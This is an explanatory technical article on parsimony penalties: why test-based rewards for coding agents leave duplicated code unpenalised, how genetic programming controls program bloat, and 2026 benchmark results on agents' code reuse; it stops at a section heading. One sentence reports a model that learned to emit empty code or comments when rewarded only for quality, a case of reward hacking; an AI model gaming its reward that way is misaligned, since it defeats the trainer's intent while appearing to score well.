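# Parsimony penalties in learning signals: rewarding reuse and penalising the recreation of existing components

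## Why a reward for finished tasks leaves duplication unpenalised

A parsimony penalty lowers a system's training reward when its output is needlessly large or repetitive. The idea comes up wherever a learning system builds on its own earlier output, as with programs that evolve over many generations or coding agents that extend the same repository over many tasks. Such systems usually learn from a reward for finished tasks, which is the same whether they reuse an existing part or write it again.

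### How a coding agent learns from tests

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try a task and scoring the attempt. The score is the reward. The system's policy is the function that gives, for each situation, a probability for every action the system could take. When the system is a language model, the actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

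Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = 0 to T − 1,

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ, T is the length of the episode, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum stops at the end of the episode. Whatever happens afterwards has no place in it.

A coding agent is a language model that works in a code repository through tools such as a file editor and a command line. Its reward normally comes from running tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the agent's final patch passes and 0 otherwise. The coding model *Kimi-Dev* (2025) was trained to edit code on the same 0-or-1 signal, with no credit for format or process. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the pass-all-tests reward a standard recipe, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues,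 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that results from running code remain the dominant signal. A reward that depends only on whether the task got done is a completion-only reward.

Many of these systems use group-relative training, which began with the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the average of the group. Attempt i receives the advantage

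Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Take four attempts, of which three pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets about +0.58 and the failing one about −1.73. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

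### Components, reuse and clones

A component is a stored piece of work that later tasks could use, such as a function, a lemma, a tool or a skill (a procedure written as code or instructions). The library is the set of components available at a given time. When an agent needs something the library already holds, it can reuse the existing component or recreate it by writing a new one that does the same job.

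Sometimes an existing component almost fits, and the agent can generalise it to serve both the old use and the new one. In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for maintainable code, an agent has to extend a function called `add` in three steps, first to `int`, then to `float` and `double`, and then to `long long`. One generic function could handle all four types, but 17 of 23 agent configurations wrote a separate copy for each, and all the unit tests passed.

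Software engineers call two similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the usual definitions. Take this date parser as the original:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

A Type 1 clone is identical apart from spacing, layout and comments:

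```python
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split( "/" )  # day first
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

A Type 2 clone has the same structure with different names or literal values:

```python
def read_day(s):
    d, m, y = s.split("-")
    return date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
```

A Type 3 clone also has statements added, removed or modified, here to accept two-digit years:

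```python
def parse_short_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(2000 + int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

A Type 4 clone does the same or a similar job in different code:

```python
def to_date(text):
    layout = "%d/%m/%Y"
    return datetime.strptime(text, layout).date()
```

Clones and recreations overlap but are not the same. The Type 2 example is a missed generalisation, because it reads dates written with dashes, which the original cannot do. One function that takes the separator as a parameter would serve both uses. The Type 4 example is a recreation, and it is the hardest to catch because very few detection tools look for clones whose text differs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to produce mainly Type 4 clones, since a model generates code afresh where a human developer would often copy and paste.

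### The argument and what each step contributes

The case that completion-only training lets duplicates pile up has four steps:

1. Two attempts that both pass get the same reward, whether they reuse a component or recreate it.
2. Reuse costs search, and it carries a risk of misusing or breaking shared code.
3. The cost of a duplicate falls on later tasks, outside the episode that earns the reward.
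4. Training therefore does nothing to encourage reuse and may discourage it.

A little algebra separates the steps. Suppose the policy recreates an available component with probability q. It passes the tests with probability p_new when it rewrites and p_old when it reuses. The expected reward J and its slope are then

J = q · p_new + (1 − q) · p_old, and dJ/dq = p_new − p_old.

Training raises q, the probability of rewriting an existing component, if rewriting passes more often than reuse, and lowers it if reuse passes more often. If both pass equally often, the expected change in q is zero, so giving every passing attempt the same reward does not make the policy duplicate more than it did before.

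The library can still accumulate duplicates even if reinforcement learning doesn't change how often the model rewrites a component instead of reusing it. Suppose n tasks need the same component, and the model rewrites it with probability q on each task after the first. The library then ends up with 1 + (n − 1)q copies on average, with q set by earlier training. Reinforcement learning increases q only if rewriting passes more often than reuse and the reward leaves out the problems that the copies cause later.

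Habits from before reinforcement learning do seem to matter. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to debug programs using a reward from unit tests alone. Their smallest model was already making unneeded edits before this training, and the test reward did not stop it. In programs with a single-line bug, the model edited 15.3 lines on average before training and 13.8 afterwards, while the share of edited lines that the repair needed fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. On the training tasks, the average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines once the pass rate had begun to level off. Unneeded edits are a different fault from duplicated components, so the parallel is only suggestive.

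### Do passing attempts really tie?

Two responses that earn the same reward can still produce different updates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so it reinforces a short correct response more strongly than a long correct one. The effect on reuse is unclear, because calling an existing parser takes less text than writing one, but an agent that searches ten files to find the parser may produce a longer response overall.

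Any signal that ranks passing attempts by quality would break the tie between them more directly. Wu and colleagues have the model compare its own attempts at a task, and their criteria for judging passing attempts include whether the fix is targeted and avoids brittle or unnecessary changes. In their main experiments, however, they adjusted only the rewards of failed attempts, so passing attempts still tied.

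### Does reuse cost more than rewriting?

A completion-only reward does not directly penalise searching, but searching uses up part of a limited episode. Wu and colleagues allowed 40 steps per training attempt, so an agent that spent eight of them looking for a helper function would have eight fewer for fixing the bug.

The other risk is that editing shared code can break its callers. An agent that changes `parse_date` to accept a new format can break every caller, while a private copy breaks none of them. Some rewards add to this risk. The reward in *WEAVE* (2026), a set of linked tasks for testing and training coding agents, subtracts a penalty when tests that used to pass stop passing. This penalty is sensible, but it also makes generalising a shared function riskier than copying it.

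This is probably the weakest step of the argument. An existing component has often passed tests already, and for anything long or subtle, a new version is more likely to be wrong than a call to the old one. The step holds best for small helpers, which a capable model can rewrite correctly almost every time. It is also weaker when existing components are easier to find. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* that listing the interfaces of an agent's earlier functions raised its reuse of them from 30.0% to 67.8%, although the list came with encouragement to reuse them.

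### Who pays for a duplicate?

When a bug appears in two copies of the same code, someone has to fix both. Huang and colleagues describe the typical accident, in which a developer repairs the original function and misses the copy. Ma and colleagues add that parallel copies diverge and leave more code to read in every later turn. Svajlenko and Roy mention that cloning can also speed up development and loosen the coupling between parts of a system, so some duplicates may never cause much trouble.

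A reward for finishing one task doesn't account for the extra work that its design causes in later tasks. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-search tool that an agent builds in five stages. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes its handling of Python at the start faces rewrites at the second and fifth stages, but a reward for the first stage alone cannot reflect them. Orlanski and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that start from human-written repositories, because the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions. The same is true of training on isolated issues, each with a fresh copy of somebody else's code.

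Training over chains of tasks would make the score reflect some of the problems that duplication causes in later tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) includes a reward variant that gives a bonus of 1.0 only when both tasks in a two-task chain succeed.

Training on a chain of tasks does not guarantee that duplication is penalised. In *CoReMem*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) train agents on successive tasks in one repository, where each task inherits the files left by the previous one. They argue that agents normally learn to solve tasks from scratch and so may overlook information that would save them work. Their reward is based on the current session's success and number of steps. Clutter therefore lowers the reward of the session that has to work around it, but not that of the session that left it behind.

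Scoring only completion also limits how much a chain of tasks can penalise duplication. A duplicate lowers the reward only if it makes a later task fail, and Ma and colleagues saw duplication build up over five-turn chains while pass rates barely changed. Chains would penalise duplication most if they were long, included changes to earlier code, and lowered the reward for extra effort as well as for failure.

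### Ten tasks and one date parser

Suppose ten tasks each need the three-line `parse_date` function above, and the tests check only the dates that come out. One policy always rewrites the parser. Another writes it once and calls it in the nine remaining tasks. If every attempt passes, the results are:

| | Always rewrite | Write once and call |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 10 | 10 |
| Parsers in the library | 10 | 1 |
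| Lines of parser code | 30 | 3 |
| Places to edit if the date format changes | 10 | 1 |

Now suppose that one call in fifty fails because the agent runs out of steps while searching or passes the date in the wrong format. "Write once and call" then has an expected reward of 1 + 9 × 0.98 = 9.82, against 10 for "always rewrite", so training moves the policy towards rewriting.

An eleventh task then requires every part of the program to accept two-digit years. Suppose the agent finds and correctly edits any given parser with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It succeeds 95% of the time with one parser but only about 60% of the time with ten (0.95 to the tenth power). Over all eleven tasks, the expected totals are 10.77 for the small library and 10.60 for the large one, so the small library is now ahead.

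A trainer who scores each task as its own episode never sees those totals. The loss of 0.35 counts only against the eleventh attempt, and no update assigns it to the attempts that made the copies. The probabilities here are invented, and with other numbers rewriting could still earn more over the whole chain. For example, if the date format never changes, ten parsers are fairly harmless.

### Adding a parsimony term

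Instead of waiting for the later cost to appear, a trainer can put an estimate of it into the episode that creates the duplicate:

reward = task reward + λ × parsimony term

The parsimony term falls with size or with recreating existing components, or rises with reuse. The weight, λ, sets how much parsimony counts relative to finishing the task. The bound limits how much the term can add or subtract in one episode. Gating applies the term only to attempts that complete the task.

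In the date-parser example, suppose the penalty term is −1 for each recreation and 0 otherwise, with weight λ. "Always rewrite" then earns 10 − 9λ over the ten tasks, and "write once and call" overtakes it when λ exceeds 0.02, the gap between the two pass rates. The term also changes the advantages in a group where every attempt passes. If one of four attempts calls the existing parser and three rewrite it, the first gets a positive advantage and the others a negative one, whereas a completion-only reward gives all four zero. If reuse lowers the pass rate by more, λ must be larger, and a large enough λ begins to compete with the reward for completing the task.

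Rewards for other qualities of code already combine the test result with a second term. Zhan and colleagues give two thirds of the weight to the test result and one third to a score for precise edits. Wu and colleagues bound their added term so that every passing attempt still outranks every failing one. Li and colleagues gate the penalty for steps on success. A successful session loses reward for each step it took, while a failed session gets partial credit for the tests it fixed and no step penalty, which removes the incentive to give up early.

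If a parsimony reward doesn't depend on the task succeeding, the easiest way to score well on it is to write nothing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a model that learned to emit empty code or comments when rewarded only for quality. Masud and colleagues found that rewards for software tasks commonly use fixed weighted sums, and they advise against sums in which a good secondary score can offset failed tests.

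## Genetic programming: penalising the size of evolved programs

Since the early 1990s, long before coding agents, researchers in genetic programming have subtracted a weighted penalty for size from a program's performance score. They have worked out how to set the weight and found cases where the penalty stops the search from succeeding.

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) describes the standard version, which John Koza popularised. Each program is a tree with inputs and constants at its leaves and functions such as + or cos at its inner nodes, so x·x + 1 is a tree of five nodes. The system creates a population of small random trees, runs each one on test inputs, and gives it a fitness score for how close its outputs are to the right answers. Fitter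 programs are more likely to become parents. Crossover makes a child by replacing a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of the other, and mutation makes a small random change. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats. Fitness usually depends only on the outputs, so a short program and a long one that compute the same thing get the same score.

### Why evolved programs grow

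Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. It normally occurs in genetic programming unless something limits size. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) lists five theories of its cause and reports no consensus among them. The theories draw on three main ideas.

The oldest idea is that inactive code protects the working part of a program. In x + 0 × (subtree), the subtree can have any size and content without changing the output, so a crossover that lands there does no harm. A crossover that lands in working code usually makes the program worse. Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, put this into a formula for effective fitness, which determines how many unharmed copies of a program reach the next generation:

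effective fitness = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × E/A)

Here f is the ordinary fitness, p_c is the probability that the program undergoes crossover, and p_d is the probability that a crossover in working code does damage. E is the number of nodes that affect the output and A is the total number, so E/A is the chance that the crossover hits working code. If p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, a program of 100 working nodes has an effective fitness of 0.28f. Adding 900 inactive nodes raises this to 0.928f, more than three times as much, without changing what the program computes.

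Another idea is that large solutions outnumber small ones. With the four arithmetic operations and the constants 0 and 1, the function x can be written as one tree with a single node or as six trees with three nodes (x + 0, 0 + x, x − 0, x × 1, 1 × x and x / 1). The number of trees keeps rising with size. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly preserves programs that match their parents' fitness, and most such programs are large.

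Crossover may also favour growth. Inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees. When crossover replaces one of these, the new subtree is larger on average, so the child tends to be bigger but is just as fit. Crossover also keeps producing very small programs, which are too simple to solve the problem. Selection discards them, so the average size of the parents rises.

All of these explanations require selection to depend on fitness. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Tackett's 1994 finding that average growth was proportional to selection pressure and that bloat disappeared when selection did not depend on fitness. Duplicates in a code library differ because they can accumulate at a constant rate even if training never favours rewriting.

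### What happens when nothing limits size

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reports a series of unusually long experiments that show how large programs can grow. The experiments evolved programs for the six-input multiplexer, a Boolean function in which two inputs select which of the other four becomes the output. The main runs had populations of 500 and used crossover alone. Tournament selection chose each parent as the fittest of seven programs drawn at random.

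In a typical run, every program in the population solved all 64 test cases by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. One typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. By generation 4,000 the trees had between 843 and 328,723 nodes, but every program's working code fitted within the same 721-node pattern around the root.

Programs kept growing because crossover still occasionally broke a child. Of the broken children, 90% had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. Selection removed them, which raised the average size slightly each time. In generations with no broken children, all programs had the same fitness and the average size drifted at random. Langdon therefore suggested that growth should stall near the population size multiplied by the size of the working code. For populations of 50, this gave about 25,000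 nodes. Ten such runs had a median average size of 42,507 nodes, but their largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million, so the estimate is at best a rough guide.

These programs grew by adding inert code rather than by duplicating useful parts. Langdon checked whether trees carried spare copies of the full solution as protection and found, for thousands of generations, only about one copy of it per tree. A recreated function in a repository usually runs and works, so a tool that deletes dead code would remove much of the bloat in evolved programs but leave recreated functions in place.

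Evolution behaves somewhat differently on problems with continuous scores. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved approximations to the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² for up to a million generations, and some trees reached almost 400 million nodes. In ten runs with populations of 4,000, size grew roughly as the generation number raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9, and every run hit a limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000. Fitness kept improving by tiny amounts. One run with a population of 500 found its last improvement in generation 108,763. Over the next 2,819 generations, before the run ran out of memory, the average generation contained only 0.38 programs of lower fitness, but this was enough pressure to double the average program size.

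In the later *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) grew programs of more than two billion instructions and argued that deep nesting disperses information, which makes further adaptation harder. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs written as lists of instructions for 100,000 generations. The programs reached four million instructions, and the later stages of the runs typically still produced hundreds of improvements. Large programs take a lot of computing resources but can sometimes still improve, which makes it harder to decide how strongly to penalise them.

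### The size equation

A short calculation shows how selection changes the average size. Suppose a population has N programs, and program i has size ℓᵢ and fitness fᵢ. Write μ for the mean size and f̄ for the mean fitness. Fitness-proportional selection picks program i as a parent with probability fᵢ / (N f̄). If crossover treats both parents symmetrically, it removes as many nodes as it inserts on average, so the expected mean size μ′ of the next generation equals the expected size of a selected parent:

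E[μ′] = Σ ℓᵢfᵢ / (N f̄) = mean(ℓf) / f̄

Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

E[μ′ − μ] = (mean(ℓf) − μf̄) / f̄ = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

When larger programs tend to be fitter, the covariance is positive and the average program size grows. Crossover affects this growth indirectly, by determining which sizes exist and how fit they are.

Now subtract c × size from every program's fitness, where c plays the role of the weight λ. The expected change becomes

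E[μ′ − μ] = (Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ)) / (f̄ − cμ)

and it is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ).

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) derives this method, called covariant parsimony pressure, using Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait. The system recalculates c in every generation. The calculation assumes that no penalised fitness is negative, since a program cannot have a negative chance of selection.

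Take four programs with sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 5, 7, 6 and 8. The mean size is 25, the mean fitness 6.5, the covariance 10 and the variance of size 125. Without a penalty the expected growth is 10 / 6.5, or about 1.5 nodes per generation. The covariant weight is 10 / 125 = 0.08, which gives:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness after penalty | Chance after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
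| 10 | 5 | 19% | 4.2 | 23% |
| 20 | 7 | 27% | 5.4 | 30% |
| 30 | 6 | 23% | 3.6 | 20% |
| 40 | 8 | 31% | 4.8 | 27% |

The 20-node program now ranks first, and the expected size of a parent is exactly 25 nodes. The 40-node program is still the second most likely parent because it performs better than expected for its size.

The covariant weight is also the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against size, so subtracting c × size removes that trend and leaves only the differences around it. If the four fitnesses were 5, 6, 7 and 8, the slope would be 0.1 and every program would have a penalised fitness of 4. Selection would then be random even though the largest program was the best, because the formula removes the trend whether the growth is useful or bloat.

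Poli and McPhee could also let the mean size grow in some phases of a run and force it down in others, which eases this problem. To allow an expected growth of δ nodes, set the expected change equal to δ and solve for c:

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − δf̄) / (Var(ℓ) − δμ)

Allowing the original four programs to grow by one node per generation lowers the weight from 0.08 to 0.035, but someone still has to choose how much growth to allow for the task.

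The exact result also depends on fitness-proportional selection. Tournament selection uses only the ranking of the programs' fitness. With tournaments of seven, drawn with replacement, the same four programs would give an expected parent size of 37.4 without the penalty and 22.4 with c = 0.08, so the average program size would shrink with the penalty.

### Four ways to control size

A fixed weight is simpler than a covariant one, but its effect depends heavily on the value chosen. In the four-program example, c = 0.005 leaves growth almost unchanged at 1.47 nodes, and c = 0.05 cuts it to 0.71. At c = 0.2, the mean size falls by 10 nodes in one generation, and the fittest program has no chance of becoming a parent. Nordin and Banzhaf warn that the smallest change in fitness has to be balanced against the largest change in size, or the size term will outweigh the fitness change. This is a serious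 problem late in a run, when improvements are tiny and programs differ by thousands of nodes.

Researchers still commonly choose the penalty's weight by trial and error. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a system that evolves formulas as new features for tabular data, tried six values between 0.005 and 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Minimum description length avoids some of this tuning by measuring both size and error in bits.

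A size limit rejects any program above a certain number of nodes or levels. Dabhi and Chaudhary report a rule of thumb for setting the limit, which is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%. Many systems return a parent when a child is too large. Parents close to the limit have more oversized children, so these systems copy them unchanged more often, and programs near the limit accumulate in the population.

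Lexicographic parsimony pressure always selects the fitter program and, when two are equally fit, the smaller one. It needs no weight on size, but its effect depends on how often programs tie in fitness.

| Method | What the researcher sets | Effect on the four programs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | c, once | At c = 0.05, growth falls from 1.5 to 0.7 nodes | The right value depends on the problem and the stage of the run |
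| Covariant weight | A target for mean size | No expected growth | Can cancel useful growth |
| Size limit | The largest permitted size | A limit of 35 excludes the fittest program | Programs crowd against the limit |
| Lexicographic | Nothing | None, because no fitnesses tie | Acts only on ties |

The multiplexer problem has only 65 possible scores, so ties are common. The polynomial problem has a continuous score, so a program that is better by a millionth would beat a much smaller one. A pass-or-fail reward for a coding agent has only two possible scores, so size would decide every comparison between passing attempts.

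Smaller programs may also work better on new inputs. Nordin and Banzhaf compare two programs that have perfect fitness because they correctly square the four test inputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3. One has a separate `if` branch for each number, while the other computes x·x and is the only one that can also square 4. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a size penalty steers the search towards a smaller set of possible tree structures, which tightens the bound on how far performance can drop on new data. However, Dabhi and Chaudhary cite work that treats bloat and overfitting as independent problems, so reducing one may not reduce the other.

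### Collapsed populations

If the penalty's weight is too large, the population fills with tiny programs that do almost nothing. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, traced the poor average results of size penalties to populations that had collapsed in this way. Suppose ten runs without a penalty all score 90%. With a penalty, eight score 95% and two collapse to 20%, so the average falls to 80% even though most runs improved. A researcher who saw only the average might lower the weight for every run, but it would be better to detect collapse early and restart the affected runs.

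Collapse is hard to reverse because crossover can only rearrange what the population already contains. If every program is a single leaf, swapping subtrees produces only single leaves. Populations with very few programs can get stuck at small sizes even without a size penalty. In three of Langdon and Banzhaf's eleven runs with 48 programs, the population became stuck on three-node trees that returned a constant. Two of these populations escaped through crossover after thousands of generations, while the third stayed small for a million.

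Even without a size penalty, selection can also favour a worse program. In Nordin and Banzhaf's formula, losing working code that crossover might damage can raise a program's effective fitness. With the same probabilities as before, a program with fitness 10 and 100 working nodes out of 200 has an effective fitness of 6.4. If it loses 40 working nodes and its fitness drops to 9, its effective fitness rises to 6.57. An explicit size penalty adds to this pressure, so a penalty weight that looks modest may be stronger in practice.

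### When breaking ties by size blocks progress

Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* that lexicographic pressure can make a solvable problem unsolvable for a simple search, even though this pressure never prefers a less fit program.

The search keeps one tree. At each step it inserts, deletes or substitutes a random leaf, and it keeps the new tree if it is at least as fit as the old one. With lexicographic pressure, it rejects a new tree that is equally fit but larger. Each leaf is labelled with one of the variables x₁ to xₙ or its negation, and the tree's structure has no effect on the score. In the problem +c-MAJORITY, the tree scores one point for each variable xᵢ that has at least c more positive leaves than negative ones.

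Suppose c = 2 and the tree has no leaf for variable 1, so it needs two x₁ leaves to earn the point. Adding the first makes the tree larger without changing its fitness, so lexicographic pressure rejects it. Once the tree has no spare leaves to relabel, the search is permanently stuck. Allowing the search to insert c leaves in one step barely helps, because the chance of choosing the right ones is only of order 1/nᶜ.

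Without the tie-break, the first leaf can survive until the second arrives. Kötzing and colleagues found that this search solved the problem efficiently in experiments, but they did not prove that it always would. They proved that a crude form of crossover lets the search succeed even with the tie-break. This crossover joins two whole trees and then removes leaves that contribute nothing, so one tree can supply the pairs of leaves that the other lacks.

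Programmers also often make changes that help only later. A developer may add a parameter to a function before any caller uses it, or write a shared helper before switching the second use to it. A penalty applied after every small edit would discourage these steps. Applying it once, at the end of the refactoring, would allow time for the savings to appear.

Kötzing and colleagues also constructed a problem with the opposite result. In 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, a variable scores only if at least two thirds of its leaves are positive. A lead of one leaf is worth 1.5 points, two 1.75 and three 1.875, so each extra copy adds less than the one before. The search solves this problem efficiently with the size tie-break. Without it, bloat slows the search so much that it cannot finish in polynomial time.

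### When it speeds the search up

Two older test problems, ORDER and MAJORITY, also favour small programs, though less than one might expect. Lissovoi and Oliveto explain that ORDER imitates conditional statements, where one piece of code can prevent another from running, while MAJORITY imitates programs that add up evidence from many parts. In ORDER, a variable scores if a positive leaf for it comes before any negative one. In MAJORITY, a variable scores if it has at least one positive leaf and at least as many positive leaves as negative ones.

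*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) analyses how long the one-tree search takes. With n variables and a starting tree of T leaves, the search with the size tie-break takes time proportional to T + n log n on both ORDER and MAJORITY. The paper proves that without the tie-break, MAJORITY takes at most on the order of T log T + n(log n)³ steps. For ORDER without the tie-break, the best known bound was n times the largest size the tree reaches during the run, which is of little use unless something else limits that size.

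The guaranteed advantage on MAJORITY is therefore small. The two upper bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, and for larger n Doerr and colleagues did not prove that the search without the tie-break is slower, since their lower bound for it is the same T + n log n. MAJORITY and +c-MAJORITY differ in the size of the step needed to raise the score. In MAJORITY a single positive leaf is enough once the negative ones have gone, so the tie-break removes redundant leaves without preventing the search from reaching a higher score.

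### Functions that a program can reuse

None of these penalties measures whether a program reuses its own parts. Koza's automatically defined functions, which he described in a 1994 book, make such reuse possible. They are subroutines that the main program or other subroutines can call, and they evolve together with the code that calls them.

Nordin and Banzhaf worked out when a subroutine shortens a program. Suppose a block of B nodes occurs n times, a call takes k nodes, and defining the subroutine adds D nodes of overhead. Replacing the copies with calls then saves

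B(n − 1) − kn − D nodes.

With k = 2 and D = 5, a 12-node block that occurs twice saves 3 nodes, but a 5-node block must occur four times to save any. Nordin and Banzhaf argue that this is why automatically defined functions tend not to appear on simple problems, where few blocks repeat.

A subroutine can spread even without an explicit penalty, because shortening the working code makes crossover less likely to disrupt it, but the benefit can be slight. With the same probabilities as before, if a subroutine saves 30 of the 100 working nodes in a 1,000-node program, the program's effective fitness rises from 0.928f to about 0.948f. A program with no inactive code gains nothing, since all its nodes are working nodes with or without the subroutine. Nordin and Banzhaf mention early experiments that supported their explanation but left a more rigorous test for later work.

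An explicit size penalty increases the reward for replacing copies with calls, but it rewards any other reduction of the same size equally. Deleting 30 inactive nodes increases the reward as much as removing 30 duplicated ones, and it is usually easier. In Langdon's program from generation 400, 15,384 of the 15,495 instructions were inactive, so almost all of the possible reduction in size was unrelated to reuse.

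The penalty also reflects only reuse within a single program. The first time a block appears, putting it in a subroutine adds k + D nodes, or 7 in the example above. If the second use comes in a different program, the first program is still penalised for those extra nodes, and the reuse does not make it any smaller.

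## Coding agents that rewrite functions they already have

Coding agents can often reuse code from earlier tasks, because it stays in the repository and later tasks could call it. Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents build on existing code and how much they repeat.

### How RepoReuse measures reuse

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoReuse, from five mature Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. It has 75 chains of five tasks. In each task, the agent adds a new module, usually with three functions, to the library. The next task starts in a new session without the earlier conversation, but the agent's earlier files stay in place, even if they failed their tests.

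A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote each task by following calls between functions in a library, collecting a few related functions, and writing a reference solution that calls them. From the second task on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier tasks. The agent sees a description of the required behaviour that never names the library functions, so it has to find them itself. But the description lists the interfaces of the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourages reusing them.

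The functions that the reference solution calls are the targets. RepoReuse has three main measures:

- The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls directly.
- Recall is the share of targets of which the agent read at least one line during the current task.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of chains that contain at least one reimplementation so far.

New code reimplements a target function if it calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls, but not the target itself. Python's built-in functions do not count, and the rule covers only targets that call at least three other functions. Suppose `load_sales` calls `fetch_rows`, `fix_dates`, `convert_prices`, `drop_refunds` and `sort_rows`. A new function that calls four of these five, but not `load_sales`, reimplements `load_sales`.

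This rule can catch a copy whose text looks nothing like the original. It misses a rewrite that uses only built-in functions, and it could wrongly flag code that uses the same helpers for another purpose. The reuse rate depends on the reference solution, which is only one possible design, so an agent that solves the task well with a different library function gets no credit for the target. Changes in the reuse rate over time and differences between settings are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

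The rules also prevent agents from editing existing files, so an agent can call an old function or write a new one, but it cannot generalise the old one to cover a new use.

### What happens over five tasks

Ma and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 tasks. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. One of the two, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The averages over the eight combinations were:

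| | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets the new code called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own earlier functions the new code called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a reimplementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the relevant library code later in the chain, but they called almost as much of it as before. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents copied the calls from their own earlier modules. Copying saves reading, but an agent that has not read a function may miss its conventions.

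Every combination of model and harness read at least 98.9% of the target functions it had written itself, but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. The agents had the interfaces in the task description and had opened the code, so failing to find the functions cannot explain much of the gap. Qwen3.7-plus had the steepest decline, losing 23 to 24 percentage points between the second task and the fifth. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most code, but even in its better harness it did not reuse 24.3% of the library targets and 13.6% of its own functions.

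In one chain of seaborn tasks, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash missed a chance to reuse its own function. In the fourth task, it wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The fifth task asked for a summary of centred values by category. The agent read all of its earlier function, then wrote the conversion, grouping and centring again in a 262-line module. The reference solution took 68 lines because it called the earlier function. Both versions passed all ten tests. The agent had some reason to start again, because the old function returned nested tuples, which are awkward to calculate with, and it could not edit the old file to split out the centring step.

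The share of chains containing a duplicate is cumulative and can never fall, so its rise does not by itself show that agents were getting worse. If every task had the same independent 13.8% chance of a reimplementation, 52% of chains would contain one after five tasks (1 − 0.862⁵), slightly above the observed 50.8%. The figures are therefore consistent with a steady rate of duplication, like the constant q in the earlier calculation of how copies build up. The decline in self-reuse is better evidence that behaviour changed along the chain, although later tasks may also have differed in how well the old functions suited them.

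Pass rates barely changed over the five tasks, but models that reused more code also produced correct code more often. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash passed every test in 66% to 72% of its tasks, while Qwen3.7-plus, which called the fewest library functions, did so in 28% to 30%. A stronger model may be better at both finding code and writing it. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that calling existing code makes agents fail more often, and a completion-only reward would actively teach them to rewrite that code only if it did.

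### Listing interfaces or supplying the full source

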